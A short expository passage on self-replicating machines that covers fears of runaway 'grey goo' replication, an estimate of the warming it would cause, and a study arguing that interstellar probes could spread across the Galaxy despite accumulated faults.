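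Ellery also doubts that people will refuse to build replicators, because the machines would be so useful. Ellery thinks the public's fear of "grey goo", in which replicators multiply out of control, is greatly exaggerated, but argues that designers must address both the fear and the real risk. Ellery cites an estimate that runaway replication on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4 °C within two years. People would notice this warming, but perhaps too late to do much about it.

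Faults might stop a runaway group without any help from people, as Kowald's model of declining probes suggests. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, examined the claim that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. After considering growth rates, propulsion, the size of the initial industrial base, and the motives of the builders and the machines, Ashworth concluded that probes could spread freely across the Galaxy if conditions were favourable at the start. Their absence from the solar system would then suggest that industrial civilisations are uncommon, though one or a few could still exist. If Ashworth is right, designers cannot count on accumulated faults to stop a group that has escaped its other limits.
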